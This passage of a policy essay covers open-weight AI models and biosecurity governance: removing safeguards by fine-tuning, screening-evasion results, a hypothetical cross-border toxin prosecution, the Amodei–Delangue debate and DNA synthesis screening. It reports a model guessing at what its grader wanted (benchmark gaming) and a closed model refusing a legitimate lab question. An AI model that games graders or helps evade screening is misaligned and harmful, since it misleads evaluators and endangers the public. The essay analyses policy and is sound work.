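The dispute does not directly threaten the companies' bans on help with biological and chemical weapons, since American law also forbids the military to use those weapons. It is a much greater threat to rules against helping with conventional weapons. If a developer trained its model to refuse to design missiles and would not make an exception for the US military, the department could cite the September ruling and argue that it had the same reason to fear the product.

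## Downloadable models and enforcement across borders

Anthropic could ban the scientists described in its September report because it controls access to Claude. The Chinese company Moonshot AI could not stop someone who had downloaded its Kimi K3.1 Pro from using it, because anyone with enough chips can run a copy without an account. Moonshot does not see what these users ask and cannot take the copies back.

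The developer also loses control of the safeguards once people can download the model. A filter on the developer's servers does not protect copies that run elsewhere. A model's training to refuse stays in the weights, but Bengio and colleagues report that people can disable such safeguards by retraining a model on harmful examples. If a government later fined the developer or made it withdraw the model, existing copies would still work.

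The size of the best open-weight models limits the problem somewhat for now. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "3T-class", meaning roughly three trillion parameters, which is far too big for a home computer. Many users will therefore go through hosting companies, which governments could require to keep records and close accounts. But an attacker with money could rent chips and run a private copy, and smaller models are improving quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware trail the best models by a year or less.

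### How far open models are behind

Companies in three countries released large open-weight models in the autumn of 2026. The Paris company Mistral published its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Amazon published Ergo on 1 December.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released, and Ergo was 175 days behind. The lag grows every day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December Kimi's was 93 days. Companies may also have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

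Other estimates of the gap are longer. Epoch AI put the average at four months for the first part of 2026. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for. Britain's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months in hacking in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Barry reached a similar figure in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

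Biology matters more for weapons, but there seems to be no published estimate of how many months downloadable models trail closed ones in dangerous biology. The nearest recent evidence is LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, which tested Kimi K3, the model Moonshot released in July, on drug development and the analysis of large biological datasets. Kimi K3's coding scores rivalled those of much newer models, but on the biology tasks it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. That suggests a gap of five or six months in ordinary biology.

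On a more worrying test, which measures practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model in August 2025, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Closed models have improved since then. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, got about 61% on a virology test where experts average 21.6% (SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026)). If open models trail by five or six months on this test too, anyone will be able to download a model that scores as well by about May 2027.

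Open models are much further behind closed ones in caution. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI for biological risk, gave 52 models about 400 questions that they should refuse to answer for the general public. The most cautious closed model refused almost all of them, while the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half (*Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*).

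A developer can try to build safeguards that still work after a model is downloaded, most simply by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the model. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained a version to behave badly and found that even this version did not reach OpenAI's High threshold. Bengio and colleagues consider the effect of such safeguards against real attackers uncertain, partly because nobody has a reliable way to measure it.

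### A developer in China, a user in Canada and deaths in Germany

Suppose a company in China publishes a powerful model. A man in Canada, whom the company has never heard of, downloads it, removes its refusals and uses it to work out how to make a toxin. He mails the toxin to Germany, where it kills two people.

Prosecuting the man is relatively easy. Germany can charge him with murder because the deaths happened there, and Canada extradites its own citizens. Canada could also try him for making the weapon. The police might find the model and his questions on his computer, but if he had wiped the conversation, they could not get a copy from the developer.

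German prosecutors would have far more trouble acting against the company. German criminal law punishes people rather than companies, so prosecutors would have to charge its staff. To convict them as accomplices, they would have to prove that the staff intended to help, but engineers who published a model for the whole world did not know about this man's plan. Even with better evidence, Germany could not get Chinese staff extradited from China, which does not extradite its citizens. China could prosecute an executive itself, but Germany could not force it to.

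An executive would be less safe from arrest when travelling abroad. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, because the United States wanted to try her for misleading a bank about business in Iran. She spent almost three years on bail in Vancouver before American prosecutors agreed to a deal. China detained two Canadians within days of her arrest and released them when she went home. A country that arrested a leading Chinese AI executive would have to expect something similar. Courts normally extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both countries, and publishing a model with weak safeguards is not a crime in most countries.

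The European Commission would have a better case, because the AI Act covers models that developers give away. It could fine the company for inadequate testing or safeguards without proving that anyone there knew of the man, but would struggle to collect if the company had no assets in Europe. The Commission could also press for the model's withdrawal. Hugging Face and similar sites might then take it down, which would stop some new downloads.

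The victims' families could sue in Germany. A licence that disclaims all liability would not bind them, because they never accepted it. A new EU directive makes software companies liable for defective products put on the market after 9 December 2026, even without proof of carelessness. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and the company would probably claim that exemption. But *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) explains that giving away K3's weights could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's own computers and help it compete with American companies, a purpose that sounds commercial. The families would still have to prove that the model made a difference, and that it was defective even though the man had removed its refusals. If they won, they might need a Chinese court to enforce the judgment.

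Germany could accuse China of neglecting its duty under the Biological Weapons Convention to prevent such weapons, but China could then veto any Security Council investigation.

Most of these obstacles would disappear if the developer were Mistral or Amazon. France normally has to surrender its citizens to Germany under the European arrest warrant, the United States has an extradition treaty with Germany, and both companies have assets in Europe. But the criminal case would still fail, because nobody at the company knew about the man. Governments would therefore have to make the reckless release of a dangerous model a crime, and define it similarly enough in each country for extradition to work, before better police cooperation could be enough.

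### Amodei, Delangue and the Chinese government

The debate over open-weight models intensified in July 2026. Kimi K3 had nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies (Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026)). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed it, and Anthropic was the only leading developer that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

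Amodei replied in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Instead, he wants mandatory tests for hacking, biological and loss-of-control risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt.

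His best argument is that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. There is also some evidence that testing before release works. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its separate filters switched off, refused only 2% of requests for help getting past DNA sellers' checks. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. The release version's filters had blocked every such request throughout.

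That repair would have been much less useful if OpenAI had planned to publish the weights, because a user could have trained the refusals away. For an open model that fails a test, the main remedies are to remove the dangerous ability or not to release the model. Amodei is right that he is not asking for a ban on open models as a category, but his policy would therefore prohibit some of them in practice. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* notes that critics accuse Anthropic of protecting its business from cheaper competitors. The company does have that interest, though the tests would apply to its own models too.

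Amodei accepts that the testing would have to be global and include China. Such testing looks technically feasible. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, British and American government testers published a preliminary assessment of its hacking abilities (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). But neither government could have stopped the release if the results had been alarming. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that developers could use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, to show that a model got a certain test result without revealing its weights. This would help Anthropic more than Moonshot, which releases its weights publicly.

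Delangue, whose company Hugging Face hosts many open models, thinks unequal access is the greatest danger. He wants open-source AI to keep power from concentrating in a few companies or countries. Xinhua reports that he also warned the Security Council of a gap between attackers and defenders.

Scientists can supply some evidence for this view. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a researcher asking several models about a method for preparing patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. A molecular biologist gave Kimi K3 and a DeepSeek model 85% for their answers and the older Claude Opus 5 75%. This was one question with one grader, but it shows what a hospital laboratory could lose if only closed models were available. Openness also makes models easier to examine. LatchBio read K3's reasoning and found constant guesses about what an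 imaginary grader wanted. Outsiders might miss this habit in a model whose developer hides its reasoning.

The letter's signatories also claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. That is hard to establish even for hacking. Epoch AI reported in October that the Chinese open model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Firefox's makers can use the same model to find flaws first and fix them with a software update, but a health ministry can't distribute a vaccine that way.

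*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) proposes that anyone who claims withholding a model causes delay should name the people it delays and list what they could use instead. A government laboratory might train its own model, so it would lose little. A vaccine researcher in a country that Anthropic does not serve might lose a lot. An unskilled attacker would probably be delayed longest, but only if no other open model were as good. If France stopped Mistral from releasing a model while a better Chinese one was available, the ban would hold back Mistral but delay almost nobody else.

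China therefore has more influence over this problem than any other country, and it already regulates its developers, mainly to control the content they provide to the Chinese public. Under measures in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China must keep illegal content out of its answers. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. More than 300 had done so by spring 2025. Under a 2025 national standard, developers are expected to test their models on questions the models should refuse, with a target refusal rate of at least 95%. The required questions focus on political content and discrimination.

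These measures do not apply to developers that offer no service to the public in China, so they cover chat services much more clearly than publishing model weights for foreign users. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which an official standards committee revised in September 2025, warns that models could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, but it is guidance and carries no penalties.

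The best evidence for the Chinese approach is the government's existing system for checking models before the public can use them. The United States mostly lacks such a system, and China could add biological tests to its own. Moonshot's decision to cut hacking data also suggests Chinese developers can show restraint. SecureBio's results suggest otherwise for biology, since Chinese companies make many of the leading open models and none of the open models it tested refused even half of the dangerous questions.

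### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Some controls work no matter who trained the model. Scientists often order DNA from companies that make it to a customer's design. A company can compare each order with the genes of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. An attacker who got a design from a downloaded model might still have to order the DNA, and the company could refuse.

Many DNA companies already screen orders voluntarily, but an attacker needs only one that does not. Emily Leproust, who runs the DNA company Twist Bioscience, has said that the vast majority of her competitors are good actors and some are not, according to *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026) by ARI, a group that campaigns for mandatory screening. In January 2026, ARI noted that American law did not require screening.

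The United States has a partial rule on gene synthesis screening. A 2024 framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise the framework, add enforcement, and find a way to cover buyers without federal funds. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* calls those buyers the current gap.

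A Senate bill would close much of that gap. Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 29 January. According to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, companies would have to screen orders, verify customers' identity and submit to audits. Civil penalties could reach $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company. The bill does not appear to have passed a Senate committee. LeoDex's *OpenAI, Anthropic push Congress to regulate synthetic DNA sales* reports that Amodei and Altman have signed a letter asking Congress to regulate DNA sales. Their request is sensible, though it is also easy for them to make because other companies would do the screening.

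The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member governments. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. Criminal laws on weapons and the EU's AI Act place some limits on the misuse of AI in biology, so Gounder (2026) goes too far in *Anthropic report*, a physician's newsletter, when she complains that there are "no legal guardrails" against it. The phrase is a fair description of most DNA sales.

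Tests of screening have had mixed results. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised pieces of a dangerous virus, harmless by themselves, from 38 companies, and 36 sent them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. SecureBio found in a test that a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards was good at getting orders past commercial screening software, though every version with OpenAI's full safeguards refused to try.

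Screening software therefore needs regular updates, and audits should include test orders. Even perfect screening would miss weapons that do not require ordered DNA, such as nerve agents. It also would not have stopped the man in Canada if he had obtained his toxin from a natural source.

### Biological data and design software

Governments could also restrict the data used to train specialised biological models. A model trained without the genes of human viruses should be worse at designing them. The makers of Evo 2, a large open model trained on DNA, left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants for this reason. But GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that general-purpose AI agents can help people remove such safeguards from open biological models. For example, a user could train the model further on the missing data, much of which is freely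 available.

That makes unpublished data the more promising target. In early 2026, Jassi Pannu, Doni Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in the journal *Science* that governments sort biological data into levels, like laboratory safety levels. Most data would stay open, and only approved researchers could use the small part that would most increase a model's ability to help make a virus more dangerous. This would hinder vaccine research, but much less than closing the public databases would.

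Existing laws on biological data mostly don't cover pathogens. Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has restricted sales of large sets of Americans' genetic data to China and several other countries, and China limits exports of human genetic material and data, but neither country's rules cover the genes of viruses. An American executive order of November 2025 set up a platform for AI research on federal scientific data, with security requirements for outside users that could protect sensitive pathogen data, but only if it belongs to the government. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) notes that companies increasingly keep valuable biological data to themselves for commercial reasons, which may restrict access to it more than any of these rules do.

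Design software is even less regulated. In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 57 leading biological AI tools and put 13 in the highest category of concern. Eight of the 13 were fully open. Since 2021, American export controls have covered some software for machines that assemble DNA, but they exclude most software published for anyone to download.

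Some companies now offer design tools only through a website, where they can check users and keep records. NTI points out that this also makes it harder for outsiders to learn what the tools can do. A law could require website-only access for the riskiest new tools and give government testers access to them. It could not withdraw the eight tools that were already open, and a university in another country could still publish the next one.
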